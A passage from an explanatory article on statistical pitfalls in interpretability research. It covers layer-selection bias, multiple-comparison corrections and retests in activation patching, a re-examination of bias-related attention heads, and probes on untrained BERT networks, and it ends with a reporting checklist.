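The last row is the right one, because the researchers would have reported whichever combination scored highest. If none of the 160 combinations were truly better than the baseline and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would still restore 16 of the 30 answers on average. The Bonferroni correction may be too strict here, but checking this with a max-statistic test requires the results for each problem.

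The paper also includes a retest with the same layer and patch length, in which patching restored 27 of 60 new answers, or 45% (95% Wilson interval about 33% to 58%). This is a single test of a fixed location, so its one-sided p-value of about 0.01 needs no correction. The drop from 60% to 45% is unsurprising after a search over 160 combinations. Pooling the two sets to report 45 of 90, or 50%, would reintroduce some of the selection bias.

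The evidence supports this sentence:

> With the layer and patch length fixed in advance, patching at layer 20 restored 27 of 60 new answers (45%, 95% interval 33 to 58%), compared with a baseline of 30%.

The retest included only layer 20, so the sentence contains no claim that this layer is the best. It also contains no claim that the model stores the answer there, because the researchers didn't check whether random activations would work equally well. The improvement over the baseline could be between about 3 and 28 points.

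Even this modest sentence depends on the 60 problems being independent and the baseline being well established, so a reader should check both. If the problems were 20 originals with three wordings each, and results for the same original correlated at 0.5, they would carry only as much information as 30 independent problems. The interval would then widen to about 29 to 62%, which includes the 30% baseline. Separately, if the baseline came from only 60 other problems, the one-sided p-value would rise from 0.01 to about 0.045.

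### A search confined to the last layer

A correction for the number of layers can't help if the researchers decided where to look before the scan began. In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed reducing social bias by switching off attention heads. They asked models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and had another model judge each answer as fair or unfair. They then switched off the heads that contributed strongly to unfair answers but not to fair ones. In single-turn conversations where the models had to answer directly, the share of unfair answers fell from 57.9% to 28.5% on a Llama model and from 31.7% to 10.8% on a Qwen model.

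The claim about layers comes from a preliminary experiment on the Qwen model. Han and colleagues recorded how the heads in the final layer responded to questions with fair and unfair answers. Switching off the heads linked to unfair answers changed the unfairness score by up to 18 points when the model answered directly, compared with at most 2 for heads linked to fair answers. They concluded that a small group of late-layer heads had disproportionate control over biased behaviour. But they considered only heads in the final layer, so the experiment couldn't have identified any in an early layer. Correcting for the layer's 28 heads would strengthen the claim that some of them matter, but would provide no evidence about the other 27 layers.

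*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* applied the scoring method to every layer of the same two models, using two versions of the score and two automatic labellers. None of the eight combinations of model, score and labeller showed the late concentration. In seven of them, by the study's count, the bias-related heads were earlier than they would be if spread evenly across the layers.

The two versions were necessary because the original paper leaves a choice open. A head's score measures how strongly its output points in a reference direction, which the researcher builds from activations on the model's response. The original paper doesn't specify which layer should supply those activations. The re-examination tried both the head's own layer and the final layer:

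| Model | Reference taken from | Average layer | Average if evenly spread | p, earlier than even | Share in last four layers (if even) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Head's own layer | 11.72 | 13.5 | 0.011 | 6.7% (14.3%) |
| Qwen | Final layer | 13.63 | 13.5 | 0.572 | 15.0% (14.3%) |
| Llama | Head's own layer | 13.67 | 15.5 | 0.021 | 7.3% (12.5%) |
| Llama | Final layer | 13.09 | 15.5 | 0.002 | 9.9% (12.5%) |

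On Qwen, switching between the two versions of the score moved the average by almost two layers, from clearly early to not detectably early or late. Correcting for the number of layers wouldn't reveal this problem, because both versions use the same 28 layers and each p-value can be valid for its own version.

The table also suggests that the count of seven may be too high. With the final-layer reference, Qwen's average is slightly later than an even spread, and the study reports that changing the labeller moved the averages by no more than 0.02 layers. That would leave six early combinations. The main finding holds either way, because no combination is significantly late.

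The result also depends on how the layers are put on a common scale. Activations tend to grow with depth, so a ranking by raw score would favour late heads regardless of their function. Both studies therefore standardise the scores within each layer, which makes them average zero for both fair and unfair answers. If all the heads in one layer contributed more to unfair answers by the same amount, that layer wouldn't stand out. So the averages in the table show where the pattern across heads differs most between fair and unfair answers, which isn't necessarily where most of the bias arises. The re-examination was also much smaller, with 60 questions against 2,516, and used simple rules instead of a judge model to label the answers.

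Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) note in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the ranking can also depend on whether a patching study measures its effect in logits or probabilities. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper found that both explanations were partly right but not comparable, because the experimental methods differed.

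One remedy is a multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports all the results, much as *Explanation Multiplicity* did with its 7,561. But listing the choices may not explain the disagreement. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a study in which independent teams analysed the same question, and the choices the organisers identified explained only 2.6% of the variance in results. A reader usually can't rerun a paper's analysis, but can ask whether each setting would have allowed the opposite result.

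### Broken answers and a wrong suspicion

The re-examination also tested the effect of turning off the selected heads. Turning off one set appeared to reduce the Llama model's unfairness rate by 12.7 points, but 25 of the model's 80 answers had become impossible to classify, so the study excluded that result. Garbled text can be mistaken for a refusal to take sides, which the labelling rules count as fair. None of the other sets chosen by the method reduced unfairness.

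The choice of control mattered too. The study compared the selected heads with ten random sets from the same layers. On Qwen, nine of the random sets left the answers readable when switched off, and they gave unfairness rates between 64% and 100%. The rate with no heads switched off was 76%. With only one random control, the same selected heads could therefore have looked helpful or harmful, depending on which set was used.

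Rival explanations need testing as well. The head scores had a correlation of −0.95 with a map built from response length alone, which suggested that the method was detecting short answers instead of bias. Four further checks supported this explanation. The model was then told to answer in one short sentence, which cut responses to about ten tokens on average. Length now explained 1% of the variation in scores, but the fairness label still had a correlation of 0.69 with them, so the study rejected the length explanation. Across four prompts, the choice of prompt alone explained 64% of the variation. The study still couldn't attribute the scores to bias, because with short answers the "unfair" label almost always coincided with the answer naming a social group.

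### Probes that work on an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates false findings in a BERT network with random weights. The study ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens. It then tested whether each layer's principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, were correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some layer-component pairs had p-values below 0.05, even though the network was untrained.

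These pairs can arise by chance. The paper deliberately left out any correction, to imitate the original salmon study, and warns that such weak correlations probably wouldn't survive one.

A probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than guessing in cross-validation. Correcting for multiple comparisons may not remove this result, because the probe can be detecting a real difference between reviews. Random weights transform the input but preserve information about its words, so a review containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "superb". With enough labelled examples, a probe can learn this difference. Its accuracy would also pass a stricter threshold and a held-out test, because the words are just as informative in new reviews.

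The paper therefore recommends comparing the trained network with untrained copies. It trained probes on 1,000 sentences at each layer of a trained BERT and of 100 copies with fresh random weights. Probes on every trained layer predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so the result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. On a different task, identifying parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, probes on the middle layers did beat those on the random copies.

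The conclusions that a comparison with a randomised model can support depend on which parts of the model are randomised. To test whether Pythia-160M represents where places are, the paper kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. With random layers, this fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. This shows that training helped those layers represent location beyond what was already in the embeddings.

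This comparison needs its own multiple-comparison correction when a paper uses it to pick a layer. With 100 random copies, even the smallest possible p-value would be 0.12 after a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, so a max-statistic test is the better choice. The layer's advantage still has to be measured on data not used to choose it, which is why Jeon and colleagues ask for both a validation-selected layer and an untrained copy of the model.

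| Problem | Does correcting the p-value fix it? | Does scoring on held-out data fix it? | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of many useless layers looks significant | Yes | Yes | |
| A real effect is too large at the best layer | No | Yes | |
| A probe reads words that any network would pass on | No | No | Untrained networks |
| A patch works by disturbing the answer | No | No | Random activations |
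| Broken output counts as a success | No | No | The answers themselves |
| An open setting shifts the effect to other layers | No | No | The same scan with another setting |

### What to report

A researcher can answer most of these questions for the reader in a few lines. Lan and colleagues caution against treating such guidelines as proof that a study is correct, and a paper could complete the list below while still measuring the wrong thing. The full curve belongs on the list even when the layer was chosen fairly, because it lets readers tell a broad plateau from a narrow, noisy peak, as *Hidden APIs in Language Models* points out. Here is the checklist, filled in for the invented case:

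| Item | Entry for the invented case |
|---|---|
| Candidates tried | 160 (32 layers × 5 patch lengths) |
| Selection rule | Highest recovery rate |
| Data used | 30 problems for the search, 60 new ones for the retest |
| Correction | Search: Bonferroni for 160 tests, p = 0.10. Retest: one test, p = 0.01 |
| Held-out effect | 27 of 60, or 45% (95% interval 33 to 58%), against a baseline of 30% |
| Full layer curve | Recovery at all 32 layers, for each patch length |
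| Layer or band | Layer 20 only, with no claim that it beats its neighbours |
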